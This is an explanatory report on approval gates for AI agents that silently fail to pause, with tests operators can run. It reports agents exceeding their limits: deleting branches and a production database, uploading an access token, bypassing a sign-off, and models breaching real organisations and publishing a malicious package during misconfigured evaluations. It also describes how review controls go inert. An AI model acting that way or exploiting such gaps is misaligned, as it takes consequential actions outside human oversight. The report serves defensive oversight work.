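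When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because otherwise the commands "most capable of causing damage" would never reach the classifier. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode, where they can still let commands bypass human review. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of overly broad rules is incomplete, so some may remain active in auto mode too.

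System administrators have a similar habit. In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when access controls wrongly block someone. They started from anecdotal evidence that administrators often grant too much access to clear the error. Granting too much access resolves the immediate complaint, and users don't complain about having access they don't need.

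The company-reported data is limited because Anthropic and OpenAI chose what to publish, their users are mostly programmers, and neither company counted people who wrongly believed that review was on. To count them, a researcher would have to ask operators what they expect their agent to do and compare the answers with the policy it actually runs under.

### Valid settings that do the wrong thing

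Researchers have made that kind of comparison for servers and cloud software, where they could collect hundreds of support cases and read the source code. None of the studies below concerns AI agents, so their percentages can't be applied to agent settings. The studies are useful for the kinds of mistakes they found and for how developers responded.

Yin, Ma and colleagues (2011) collected 546 real configuration errors for *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*. Customers of a commercial storage system accounted for 309, and users of CentOS, MySQL, the Apache web server and OpenLDAP for the other 237. Depending on the system, 70.0 to 85.5 per cent of the errors were mistakes in setting parameters, the individual named values in a configuration.

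Between 38.1 and 53.7 per cent of these parameter mistakes broke a rule about format or permitted values, so an automatic checker could in principle have caught them. The remaining 46.3 to 61.9 per cent used legal values, as do an empty `interrupt_on` map, a Middesk threshold of 0 and a Codex sandbox set to `danger-full-access`.

Two of the study's other findings resemble problems from earlier sections. Between 12.2 and 29.7 per cent of parameter mistakes came from values that were inconsistent with each other, as `on-request` is with full access. Between 21.7 and 57.3 per cent of all errors involved configuration outside the system under study, sometimes on a different machine. An operator who looks in only one place can similarly miss OpenClaw's separate approvals document or GL AIP's environment variable.

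Users also make mistakes by keeping default settings. Wilson (2016), in *Too Many Knobs*, summarises a 2015 study of thousands of storage customers and hundreds of users of two open-source projects, which found that up to 53.3 per cent of configuration errors came from users who wrongly kept a default value. Users can make the same mistake when new agents or new connectors have a permissive default.

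### Settings that software ignores

In *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2013) tested how software reacts to bad settings. They built a tool that reads a program's source code and infers the rules its settings must follow. From a commercial storage system and six open-source servers, it inferred 3,800 rules for more than 2,500 settings. A second tool broke these rules one at a time, started the software, and ran the software's own tests. The researchers counted a reaction as bad whenever the software failed to identify the faulty setting.

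One kind of rule is a control dependency, in which one setting takes effect only if another has a suitable value. The study writes it as

(P, V, ◇) ↦ Q

where ◇ stands for a comparison such as = or ≠. The setting Q has an effect only when P ◇ V is true. In the database PostgreSQL, for example, the performance setting `commit_siblings` works only if `fsync` is on, which gives (`fsync`, 0, ≠) ↦ `commit_siblings`. To find such a rule, the tool goes to each place where the program uses Q and works backwards to the conditions the program must satisfy to get there. If one of those conditions tests P, it records a possible dependency.

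Codex's most important interaction has the same form. For ordinary commands, `on-request` has an effect only when `sandbox_mode` is not set to `danger-full-access`. The first section's pause rule is another instance, because the approval policy has an effect only when the review switch is on. The trap for operators is the reverse dependency: the switch has an effect only if the policy triggers approval requests.

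The tests produced 743 bad reactions:

| Reaction | Found | Confirmed or fixed by developers |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or hang | 26 | 21 |
| Early exit without naming the setting | 35 | 9 |
| Failed function without naming the setting | 83 | 13 |
| Setting silently changed | 378 | 317 |
| Setting silently ignored | 221 | 4 |
| Total | 743 | 364 |

Four-fifths of the bad reactions were silent, meaning the software started, passed its own tests, and gave no message that identified the problem. The researchers verified each reaction themselves, but they injected the errors deliberately, so these figures don't show how often users make such mistakes.

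Developers confirmed or fixed 84 per cent of the silent changes but less than 2 per cent of the silently ignored settings. The difference appears even within a single company. Developers of the commercial storage system accepted 72 of 74 reports about changed values and none of 83 about ignored ones, though some reports were still under investigation when the paper appeared. MySQL developers accepted 70 of 71 reports about changed values and none of 16 about ignored ones.

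The paper doesn't explain the gap, but a plausible reason is that changing a value plainly goes against what the user set, while ignoring one is often what the developers intended. The web proxy Squid, for instance, treated every on/off setting as "off" unless it contained the exact word `on`, so `yes` and `enable` both turned a feature off. Its developers fixed many parameters at once by changing the shared code that reads settings. Warning users about ignored values, by contrast, would need separate code for each dependency. LangChain's test for unlisted tools and converge-core's `no_conditions_means_no_gating` both treat the absence of a pause as correct behaviour, and the contributor to OpenHuman saw no loss in ignoring a key that had never worked.

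Some replies to the bug reports show this attitude. One developer pointed out that the manual covered the matter "near the top". Another wrote, "Most users never adjust these values. Those who do, read the code." Xu and colleagues note that the MySQL manual of the time had 4,502 pages. Agent documentation is shorter but changes faster, and some of its warnings, such as TanStack's, appear far from the settings they apply to.

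The same paper also examined 392 real cases, 246 from the storage company and the rest from users of Apache, MySQL and OpenLDAP. In 115 of them (29 per cent), the setting satisfied every rule but didn't do what the user wanted. An inert review switch is an error of this type. The software had produced a message naming the faulty parameter in only 51 cases (13 per cent), and those users still needed help.

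Software can respond to a configuration error with an ambiguous message or none at all. *Proactive detection of inadequate diagnostic messages for software configuration errors* describes a tool that injected errors into four mature programs and analysed the resulting messages. It reported 43 inadequate ones, 25 missing and 18 ambiguous. Developers confirmed 30 of these, and users in a separate study judged another 12 inadequate. *Static Detection of Silent Misconfigurations with Deep Interaction Analysis* defines a silent misconfiguration as a parameter that someone has set but that doesn't influence what the system does, usually without any error. This is very close to an inert setting, although the paper covers large software systems in general and doesn't discuss approval specifically.

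### Settings that matter only in an emergency

An approval policy can go unexamined for a long time because ordinary work doesn't depend on it. The same is true of settings that control how a server handles failures. In *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016) studied 182 such parameters in HDFS, YARN, HBase, Apache, Squid and MySQL, for tasks such as backup, recovery and error handling. They read the code that checks each parameter at start-up and the code that later uses it. Where the check could miss an error that would break the later code, they introduced the error and triggered the failure to confirm it.

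Of the 182 parameters, 107 had no dedicated check at start-up. The proportion ranged from 14.0 per cent in MySQL to 93.2 per cent in HDFS. Many of these parameters were still safe because the program used their values while starting and would have failed at once if they were wrong. But 37 parameters, or 20.3 per cent, were neither adequately checked nor used early, so a mistake in one would stay hidden until an emergency.

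HDFS, for example, stores files across many machines and can switch to a backup if its main coordinating machine fails. The switch may require a private key stored in a file. If the path to that file is wrong, HDFS still starts and works normally, perhaps for months. When the main machine fails, the backup procedure can't read the key, and the whole file system becomes unavailable.

In a large storage company's records, these hidden errors made up 47.6 per cent of customers' configuration problems but 75 per cent of the most severe ones. In one case from Squid, a wrong path that the software used only when rotating its logs left the system hanging for more than seven hours, and the problem took 48 hours to diagnose.

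Agent settings have hidden errors of this kind too. Anthropic's sample hook works until it runs on a machine without jq, and OpenClaw's `askFallback` has no effect until a prompt goes unanswered. Inert gates are harder to discover than the errors in the study, however. The procedure fails when HDFS can't find its key, so someone investigates, but an inert gate lets a dangerous action succeed, which leaves no failure to investigate.

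Dependencies between settings make this harder to check. Chen (2020) notes in *Understanding and Discovering Software Configuration Dependencies in Cloud and Datacenter Systems* that a large percentage of real configuration problems involve several interdependent parameters. Chen adds that existing tools either didn't consider these dependencies or relied on only one or two types of them. A checker that examines each setting separately would approve both `on-request` and `danger-full-access`, because each is valid on its own.

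### Kubernetes network policies and the 737 MAX alert

Network policies in Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers, are a well-known example of a setting that can have no effect. A network policy is a rule about which containers may communicate, such as one that blocks all connections to a database except those from a particular application. Kubernetes checks the rule's format and stores it, but leaves enforcement to a separate network plugin, and not every plugin supports network policies. The Kubernetes documentation warns that creating a policy without something to implement it has no effect.

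On such a cluster, the administrator can create the policy without an error and see it in the list of active objects. Containers accept all connections by default, so the database stays open to every other container. The application still works, so a test that only checks permitted traffic will pass. To find the problem, the administrator has to try a connection that the policy should block.

Kubernetes divides the labour this way for a good reason, to let customers choose their own networking software. TanStack's policy layer similarly supports several harnesses with different abilities. In both cases, one component accepts the rule and another has to enforce it, and the first may lack information about what the second can do.

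The second precedent comes from aviation. The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An alert named "AOA DISAGREE" was supposed to appear on the pilots' displays if the two sensors gave different readings. Boeing intended it as a standard feature on every aircraft. In a public statement in May 2019, the company explained that the display software had linked the alert to a separate angle-of-attack indicator, which airlines could buy as an option. In the notation of the first section,

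alert = (sensors disagree) AND (airline bought the indicator)

For an airline without the indicator, the second condition was always false, so the alert could never appear. In normal flight this made no difference, because the sensors agree and a working alert would not appear either.

Boeing's engineers found the fault in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. The company concluded that the missing alert didn't affect safety and decided to fix it in a later software update. Airlines generally learned of it only after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing alert among the contributing factors in their final report the following year. A sensor on the same aircraft had given wrong readings on an earlier flight, but because no alert appeared, that crew couldn't record one, and the maintenance staff lacked a clue that would have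 pointed to the sensor.

The alert was one of several factors, and the flight-control software that acted on the faulty sensor mattered much more. An alert also only informs pilots, whereas an approval gate can stop an action. The case is still a useful precedent because the people who relied on the alert could not have discovered the dependency through ordinary use. Boeing could have discovered it, and its decision to wait resembles the storage company's response to ignored settings.

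### Agent incidents and their causes

None of the agent incidents described in earlier sections is known to have been caused by an inert review setting. Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed an existing sign-off, and the financial firm's export had no approval step. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempting changes to a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to a model taking more initiative than the user intended.

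This is only weak evidence that inert settings cause no harm. To show that an inert setting caused an incident, an investigator would need the agent's effective policy at the time and some record that the operator believed review was on. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely include the effective policy, and evidence of what the operator believed may exist only in someone's memory. Attributing an incident to an overeager model can also be accurate but incomplete, since a working gate might have stopped the same action.

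Some 2026 incidents look similar but had a different cause. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure that three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations because evaluations of their hacking abilities, going back to April, were misconfigured. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

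Isolation failed in those evaluations. The tests depended on the models having no route to real targets, but one existed. Turning on a review switch, which is a separate control, would not have closed that route. The two controls also need different tests. A tester can check isolation before the evaluation starts by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, while checking an approval gate requires a tool call that the policy should hold for approval.

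## Finding out whether a gate will pause

Attempting a call that should pause is the most direct test of an approval gate, but it takes a person's time, and someone has to repeat it after each significant change. Easier checks can find many of the same faults. In some products, an operator can display the effective policy with a single command. With a little programming, an operator can also pass sample calls through the policy without running any tools. Counting pauses during ordinary work takes almost no effort, but it can be the riskiest check, because if the gate is inert, the agent acts without review for as long as the count lasts.

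### Displaying the effective policy

A settings page usually shows what the operator chose, which may differ from the effective policy once defaults and overrides apply. A display of the effective policy is most useful if it also shows where each rule comes from, so the operator knows which setting to change.

OpenClaw's *Approvals*, in its late October 2026 version, describes two commands for checking whether a gate will pause. The first, `openclaw approvals get`, shows the policy that the configuration requests, the policy in the approvals document on the machine that runs the commands, and the result of combining them. The operator has to name the right machine, because without a target the command reads the local document. Suppose an operator sets `ask` to `always` on a laptop, but the agent runs its commands on a server that still has the permissive defaults. On the laptop, `approvals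 get` would show `always`, and the operator would have to add `--gateway` or `--node` to see the server's policy.

OpenClaw reports when it can't determine the effective policy. Some older nodes can't supply the policy they have resolved, so it shows their effective policy as unavailable. If it can't read the gateway's configuration, it shows the node's document and notes that it could not compute the final policy. Showing the requested policy instead would present what the operator intended as the policy in effect.

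The second command, `openclaw exec-policy show`, shows whether an agent can use the tools that run commands, and lists the approval settings separately. With `--verbose`, it adds the source of each policy and the full tables of requested, host and effective settings. The command normally works offline, so it can establish that a local rule excludes a tool, but it can't confirm that an allowed tool will run. Adding `--session` fetches a preview based on an existing session's saved settings. OpenClaw labels the result UNVERIFIED if the inspection fails. If the inspection succeeds, the label is PREVIEW unless a policy clearly excludes the tools. OpenClaw warns that the preview may be out of date and that a running agent may be under a different policy.

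This command's output could mislead an operator. The approval settings it shows always come from the local machine, even when the session runs elsewhere, and they omit changes made inside the session with `/exec`. In the machine-readable output, `live.status: "verified"` means only that OpenClaw retrieved the preview, so a monitoring script can't use it to confirm that the gate works.

Saved approvals are also worth inspecting. If a reviewer answers "allow always" to a request from a scheduled automation, OpenClaw creates a standing grant for that command, which by default lasts until someone revokes it. `openclaw approvals grants list` shows each grant, the automation it belongs to and how often the automation has used it. OpenClaw's description of `approvals get` doesn't mention these grants, so an operator should run both commands.

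A display can reveal an override or a permissive default, but the operator still has to work out what the values mean. For example, OpenClaw's documentation doesn't make clear what `full` and `on-miss` do in combination, so an operator would see both values displayed correctly and still not know whether any command will trigger a prompt. After listing the limits of its preview, OpenClaw advises, "Verify execution in a run".

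### Dry-running the policy

A dry run passes invented tool calls through the policy's decision function and records the answers without running the tools. LangChain's test for unlisted tools, described earlier, is a dry run of a single call. An operator needs to try every tool the agent has and look for consequential ones that the policy always allows:

```
counts = {ALLOW: 0, ASK: 0, REFUSE: 0}
stopped = 0        # consequential calls with the answer ASK or REFUSE
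total = 0          # all consequential calls
always_run = []    # consequential tools that the policy never stops

for tool in running_agent.tools:
    if samples[tool] is empty:
        fail("no sample calls for", tool)
    tool_stops = false
    for args in samples[tool]:
        answer = decide(tool, args, context)    # the tool does not run
        counts[answer] += 1
        if answer != ALLOW:
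            tool_stops = true
        if tool not in read_only:
            total += 1
            if answer != ALLOW:
                stopped += 1
    if tool not in read_only and not tool_stops:
        always_run.append(tool)

if total > 0:
    coverage = stopped / total
```

Let K be the set of consequential sample calls and D(*a*) the policy's answer for a call *a*. Then

coverage = (number of calls *a* in K for which D(*a*) is "ask" or "refuse") / (number of calls in K)

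Refusals count towards coverage because a refused call can't do harm. A policy that refuses everything therefore has full coverage but never pauses, so the program also reports the three answers separately.

The list of tools must come from the running agent. If the program took the list from the approval settings, it would test a misspelt entry such as `send_emial` and never try the real tool. The program treats a tool as consequential unless someone has marked it read-only, so a new tool shows up in the results until someone classifies it. The `context` must include everything else that affects the decision, such as Codex's sandbox mode or the mode of an Azure response plan. An operator with several response plans would need a dry run for each.

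Suppose the office agent from the first section has three tools that only read, plus `send_email` and `delete_file`. The operator writes seven sample calls: one for each reading tool, emails to a colleague and a customer, and deletions of a temporary file and a signed contract. Different LangChain maps would give these results:

| Approval list | Allow | Ask | Consequential tools that always run | Coverage |
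|---|---|---|---|---|
| `{}` | 7 | 0 | `send_email`, `delete_file` | 0% |
| `{"send_emial": True, "delete_files": True}` | 7 | 0 | `send_email`, `delete_file` | 0% |
| `{"send_email": True}` | 5 | 2 | `delete_file` | 50% |
| All deletions, and emails to people outside the company | 4 | 3 | None | 75% |
| All deletions and all emails | 3 | 4 | None | 100% |

The fourth policy may be what the operator wants. Too many prompts make reviewers less careful, so 100 per cent isn't always the right target. A dry run shows which calls the policy leaves out, so the operator can decide whether to accept the omissions.

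Coverage also depends on the choice of samples. The third policy covers half of the consequential samples, but it would hold 12 of the 15 consequential calls in the example day, or 80 per cent. An operator can find the share of a day's consequential calls that a policy would hold by running a past day's logged calls through the decision function. This also gives an expected rate of pauses, which the operator needs to interpret a later count.

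If a decision depends only on the tool's name, one sample call per tool is enough. Rules that depend on the call's arguments are harder to test. converge-core's own test missed the gap at a score of exactly 1.0, and a simple `DELETE` query would not reveal the gap in LangChain's database rule. Good samples therefore include values at the edge of each rule, calls with missing arguments, and calls that combine a permitted operation with a forbidden one.

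Running many samples takes little time. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, measured an average of 0.47 microseconds for the two policy checks before each action in a simulated robot system. A policy that starts hook scripts or consults a remote service would take much longer, but a dry run of a few hundred calls should still be quick. Software could do this at startup and stop if the dry run fails.

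AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends that fixed rules, not a language model, ultimately determine which actions are risky, because malicious text in a request could cause a model to rate it as safe. Fixed rules also make a dry run repeatable. If a model makes the decision, as in Claude Code's auto mode, the result may depend on the preceding conversation, so the operator has to test each call several times in realistic conversations and report how often the model stops it.

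A dry run should also load reviewers' saved approvals, because it would otherwise miss their effect. AWS warns that a grant covering all future operations of one type "effectively [removes] human oversight from an entire class of operations".

The dry run ends when the policy returns "ask", so coverage is still 100 per cent even if GL AIP's test variable then approves every request automatically. The result is also misleading if the live agent doesn't enforce the policy's decisions, as with TanStack's "deny" rules under Codex. In a hosted product, operators may have no access to the decision function, which leaves them with only live tests.

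### Detecting vacuous passes

Counting "ask" answers is an informal version of vacuity detection, which finds specifications that pass vacuously, like the first section's rule about requests and acknowledgments. Engineers test specifications with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model of the system can reach. The checker can show an example of the failure when a specification fails, but most checkers provide no example when it passes, as Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*.

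Beer and colleagues (1997), the IBM researchers behind the 20 per cent figure in the first section, developed a way to detect vacuous passes automatically. The checker replaces part of the specification with something harder to satisfy and runs the check again. For approval, the original specification is

for every *a* in A, if P(*a*) then the software holds *a*

The checker replaces "the software holds *a*" with "false":

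for every *a* in A, if P(*a*) then false

This second statement holds only if P(*a*) is false for every call. So if both versions pass, the policy never requires approval, and the first result doesn't show whether the software can hold a call.

Beer and colleagues also produced what they called an "interesting witness", an example in which the specification holds and its condition occurs. For the acknowledgment rule, that would be a run with a request and an acknowledgment. For an approval gate, it would be a real call that the policy paused until someone answered. Kupferman and Vardi extended both methods to a wider range of specifications.

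Ben-David, Copty and colleagues report in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers in other studies did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem, which qualifies the IBM finding that such passes always pointed to a real one. They proposed checking only for conditions that never occur, which in their experience did always indicate a fault. A policy that never triggers a pause falls into this narrower category. Even so, it can be harmless if the agent has only read-only tools, so a warning should list the consequential tools as well as the number of pauses.

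Some verification products include such checks. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes an option, `--rule_sanity`, that can warn a user when a rule passes because its conditions exclude every possible case, and can detect assertions that are always true. The user can set the option to `none`, `basic` or `advanced`.

A model checker examines every state in its model, but the model may omit details that matter in the real system. A dry run uses the real decision function but tries only some of the possible calls, although it can be exhaustive for a simple policy, such as a list of tool names.

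### Running an action that must pause

A live test sends one harmless action through the whole system. The action has to match a rule that requires approval, so a read-only query won't do for most policies. For the office agent, the tester could ask for an email to a test mailbox or the deletion of an empty file. A thorough test has five steps:

1. Request the action through the channel people normally use, and confirm that the reviewer receives a request.
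2. Leave the request unanswered for a moment and check that the email hasn't arrived.
3. Reject the request and check the mailbox again.
4. Repeat the action and let the request time out.
5. Repeat it once more, approve it, and check that exactly one email arrives.

The second step would reveal a setting such as Agno's audit type, the third a LangChain rule whose condition changes during the pause, and the fourth HiveMQ's "Continue" option or a permissive `askFallback` in OpenClaw. A tester who stopped as soon as a prompt appeared would miss all of these.

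The tester should check the mailbox itself, because the agent might report that it is waiting when it has already sent the email. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* likewise recommends verifying agents in general by comparing the actual state of the world with the goal, instead of asking the model whether it succeeded. The tester should also check the log to see which tool the agent used. An agent that has both `delete_file` and a shell might delete the file with a shell command, in which case deletion through the shell needs its own rule.

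Operators can also use a live test to answer questions that documentation leaves open. To learn whether OpenClaw prompts for approval when set to `full` with `on-miss`, an operator could ask the agent to run a harmless command that isn't on the allowlist, such as one that prints the machine's name. The result would apply to that version and configuration.

Qin and colleagues tested a gate, the human override interface, by running a simulated robot with and without it. The robot, an arm on a mobile base, requested medium-risk and high-risk actions in a space it shared with people, and only some requests had approval. The system blocked every unapproved high-risk request when the interface was in place and allowed all of them when it was removed. The researchers simulated the approvals by drawing them at random, so the experiment tested the gate and not the judgment of reviewers. The result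 was also nearly inevitable, because the interface was the only component that stopped actions for lack of approval.

A second experiment is more informative about how hard a missing gate is to notice. Qin and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured performance on a broader mix of violations:

| Measure | Full system | Without the override interface |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions intercepted before execution | 97.2% | 79.3% |
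| Violations detected during execution | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| Successful recoveries from failure | 93.0% | 91.6% |

Only the first measure changed much, and the other components still intercepted most unauthorised actions. An operator who monitored detection and recovery would see almost no difference after losing the gate. A test of the gate therefore needs an action that nothing else would stop, because if a sandbox or missing permission blocks the test email, the tester can't tell whether the gate would have paused it for approval.

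A successful test covers only the tool, route and configuration tested. ZeroClaw's first approval workflow would have passed at the command line and failed through a chat service. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* treats an agent as a combination of a model, the software around it, its environment and the person or organisation that delegates authority to it. A change to any of these can invalidate an earlier result, so operators should repeat the test after software updates, new connectors and policy changes.

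### Counting pauses

An operator can also watch how often the agent pauses in normal use. If a share *p* of calls should pause, and each call is independent of the others, the probability that a working gate produces no pauses in *n* calls is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 5 per cent, the probability of no pauses in 59 calls is 0.95^59, or 4.8 per cent. In 100 calls it is about 0.6 per cent. The office agent should pause on 15 of its 200 daily calls, or 7.5 per cent, so by the same formula a working gate would go a whole day without a pause about once in 6 million days.

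| Share of calls that should pause | Silent calls until the probability is below 5% | Silent calls until the probability is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 60 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The product of *n* and *p* is about 3 in every row of the middle column. If the gate is inert, by the time the absence of pauses is significant at the 5 per cent level, the agent will on average have taken about three actions that should have waited. That might be acceptable for routine emails, but not for database deletions. For rare and serious actions, a live test is much better than counting pauses.

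The 4.8 per cent figure is the probability of silence if the gate works, not the probability that the gate works. That also depends on how likely the gate was to be inert before the calls were observed. If an operator thinks that 10 per cent of such gates are inert, 59 silent calls raise the probability that this one is inert to about 70 per cent. If the operator thinks only 1 per cent are inert, the same calls raise it to about 17 per cent. In either case a live test is sensible because it takes little effort and gives a clearer answer.

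The calculation fails if calls that need approval come in clusters, as they often do. An agent might spend an hour reading files and then send five emails in a row. Suppose it works on tasks of 20 calls each, and one task in five, at random, includes five emails. The long-run rate is still 5 per cent, but 100 calls cover only five tasks. The probability that none of them includes an email is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, instead of 0.6 per cent. The operator would need 14 tasks without a pause, or 280 calls, to bring the probability below 5 per cent.

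Counting tasks instead of calls solves this problem, but the rate can also change. An agent may have less to send at weekends, avoid a tool after a rejection, or receive a different kind of work. Reviewers can legitimately lower the rate by saving approvals. An expected rate based on last month's log may therefore be wrong this month.

Operators don't need the statistics if they have a record of what the agent did. The office agent's operator could compare the mail server's list of sent messages with the list of approval requests. If the policy requires every email to be held, a single sent message with no matching request shows a gap. This kind of comparison also works for partial gates, such as one that prompts for emails but not for deletions. An overall count of prompts would hide the missing ones.

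The checks complement each other because each is blind to some of the faults from earlier sections:

| Fault | Effective policy | Dry run | Live test | Pause count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval list is empty or misspelt | Visible if the reader compares it with the agent's tools | Found | Found | Found after enough calls |
| One tool is missing from a partial list | Visible on the same condition | Found | Found only if the test uses that tool | Missed unless the operator counts each tool separately |
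| An older Letta agent lacks the new requirement | Visible in that agent's own record | Found if the run includes that agent | Found if the test uses that agent | Found if the operator counts each agent separately |
| A test setting approves every request | Visible if the display includes environment variables | Missed | Found | Missed, because requests still appear |
| Unanswered requests go ahead | Visible if the display includes the timeout rule | Missed | Found if the tester lets a request expire | Missed |

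### Evidence for an auditor

An auditor usually has to rely on records. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent last quarter. Different records support different parts of that claim:

| Record | What an auditor could conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file with review enabled | The switch was on in that file | Whether the policy ever required approval and whether the live agent used the file |
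| Snapshot of the effective policy | How the settings combined on one machine at one time | Later changes, session overrides and who answered requests |
| Approval log | The agent made certain requests, and they received certain answers | Which actions produced no request, and whether a person gave the answers |
| Approval log and mail server records together | Which emails had an approved request | Whether reviewers considered the requests properly |

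An empty approval log could mean that the agent did nothing consequential, that the policy never required approval, or that the software failed to record approval requests. Any messages from the agent in the mail server's records would rule out the first explanation. A dry run of the policy in force at the time could help distinguish between the other two, if the company had kept old versions of its settings.

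AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, any escalation, and the times of the notification and the response. The two times let an auditor spot answers that came too quickly for a person to have read the request. AWS's example also records the reason for each decision. OpenClaw accepts a `--reason` when someone resolves a request at the command line but doesn't save it, so an auditor would see the decision without the explanation.

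Reports of tests also need checking. In a table that matches parts of their system to the EU's AI Act, Qin and colleagues attribute the 100 per cent block to the system "without override", but their experiment found the reverse. A compliance team that copied the table would cite the absence of the gate as evidence that the gate works.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible compliance tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An enabled setting could satisfy a checklist. A live test provides experimental evidence about the gate. But to learn whether reviewers stop dangerous actions, a company would have to put some in their queue, as Anthropic did with its testers.

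### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, as well as some AI in regulated products. An ordinary office agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants could.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

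- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. Its closest rule covers remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. An inert review switch is therefore not automatically a breach, because the provider may have other effective measures. But if people are supposed to intervene through the approval gate, an inert gate would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for effective oversight.

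A stop button may not be enough either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. One agent deleted a production database in nine seconds, which left little time for anyone to step in. Similarly, a working approval gate doesn't establish compliance by itself, contrary to what Drako's marketing suggests, because the article also covers what overseers understand and can monitor.

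The May 2026 text of the European Commission's *Article 26*, which predates that summer's amendments, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. A deployer that discovers an inert gate might have to consider whether it has reason to think such a risk exists.

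These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because delays to technical standards and national enforcement bodies had made compliance harder than expected. The National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the later deadlines first among the changes companies should prioritise.

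Once Article 26 applies, deployers will have to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, if they control the logs and no other law sets a different period. A deployer whose gate pauses nothing could keep every entry and still not discover the failure without a separate record of which actions should have paused.

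## Refusing to run with an inert setting

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT published eight design principles for systems that protect stored information. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to deny access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons. Designers of a large system will overlook some objects, and an overlooked object is safer closed than open. Mistakes are also easier to notice under a closed default. If a designer forgets to grant access, a legitimate user can't get in and soon complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition under an open default can go unnoticed because everything still works.

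An approval policy can allow a tool call, ask a person about it, or refuse it. When review is on and no rule mentions a call, asking and refusing both satisfy the principle, but allowing does not. Asking is usually better, because the operator turned on review to have a person decide. By the same principle, the call shouldn't run if nobody answers the request.

Let G be the set of calls that someone has listed for review, and E the set that someone has exempted. LangChain's permissive default is

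P(*a*) = (*a* is in G)

and the fail-safe alternative is

P(*a*) = (*a* is not in E)

If an operator writes no rules, both sets are empty. The first formula is then false for every call and the second is true for every call, so the agent either never pauses or always does.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about keeping one user out of another's data, and they left out mechanisms that only prevent mistakes and that a user can deliberately bypass. Many approval gates are closer to the mechanisms they left out. OpenClaw, for example, describes its approvals as a way to reduce accidental execution, not as a security boundary between users. The argument about unnoticed mistakes still applies, but an absolute refusal to run is harder to justify when the operator is entitled to turn the gate off. Saltzer and Schroeder also regarded their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

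### Holding every call until someone lists exceptions

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, applies the fail-safe formula directly. According to *strands.vended_interventions.hitl.hitl*, a developer who adds `HumanInTheLoop()` with no arguments gets an agent that pauses before every tool call. The developer can list exceptions in `allowed_tools`. An asterisk in the list allows every tool, and an exclamation mark before a tool's name makes the agent pause for that tool anyway.

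For the office agent, with its three reading tools, `send_email` and `delete_file`, different lists would have these effects, assuming that Strands matches names exactly and doesn't check them against the agent's tools:

| `allowed_tools` | Pauses in a day | What happens to a tool added later |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 200 | It waits |
| The three reading tools | 15 | It waits |
| `["*", "!send_email", "!delete_file"]` | 15 | It runs |
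| `["*", "!send_email", "!delete_files"]` | 12 | It runs |
| `["*"]` | 0 | It runs |

The second and third lists have the same effect today, but only the second keeps the fail-safe default. In the fourth, the misspelt `delete_files` excludes a tool that doesn't exist, so all three deletions run. A misspelling in the second list would cause extra prompts, which the developer would notice. The last list makes review inert, and the code comment for it in Strands' guide reads "disables handler". But a developer has to type the asterisk to get that result, whereas LangChain's empty map has the same effect without any such decision.

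Strands also applies the principle to the reviewer's answer. If a custom prompt returns nothing, for example because the user closed a dialog, the tool doesn't run. If the prompt's code crashes, the whole run stops.

The main objection to this design is that it could drive people to turn review off. A reviewer who faces 200 prompts a day, most of them about reading, will probably grow less careful, as Anthropic's testers did. That reviewer also has a strong reason to add the asterisk. Strands offers a milder remedy called trust. When a developer enables it, a reviewer can type "t" to approve a tool for the rest of the session. Tools marked with an exclamation mark can't be trusted this way, so the reviewer continues to get prompts for them.

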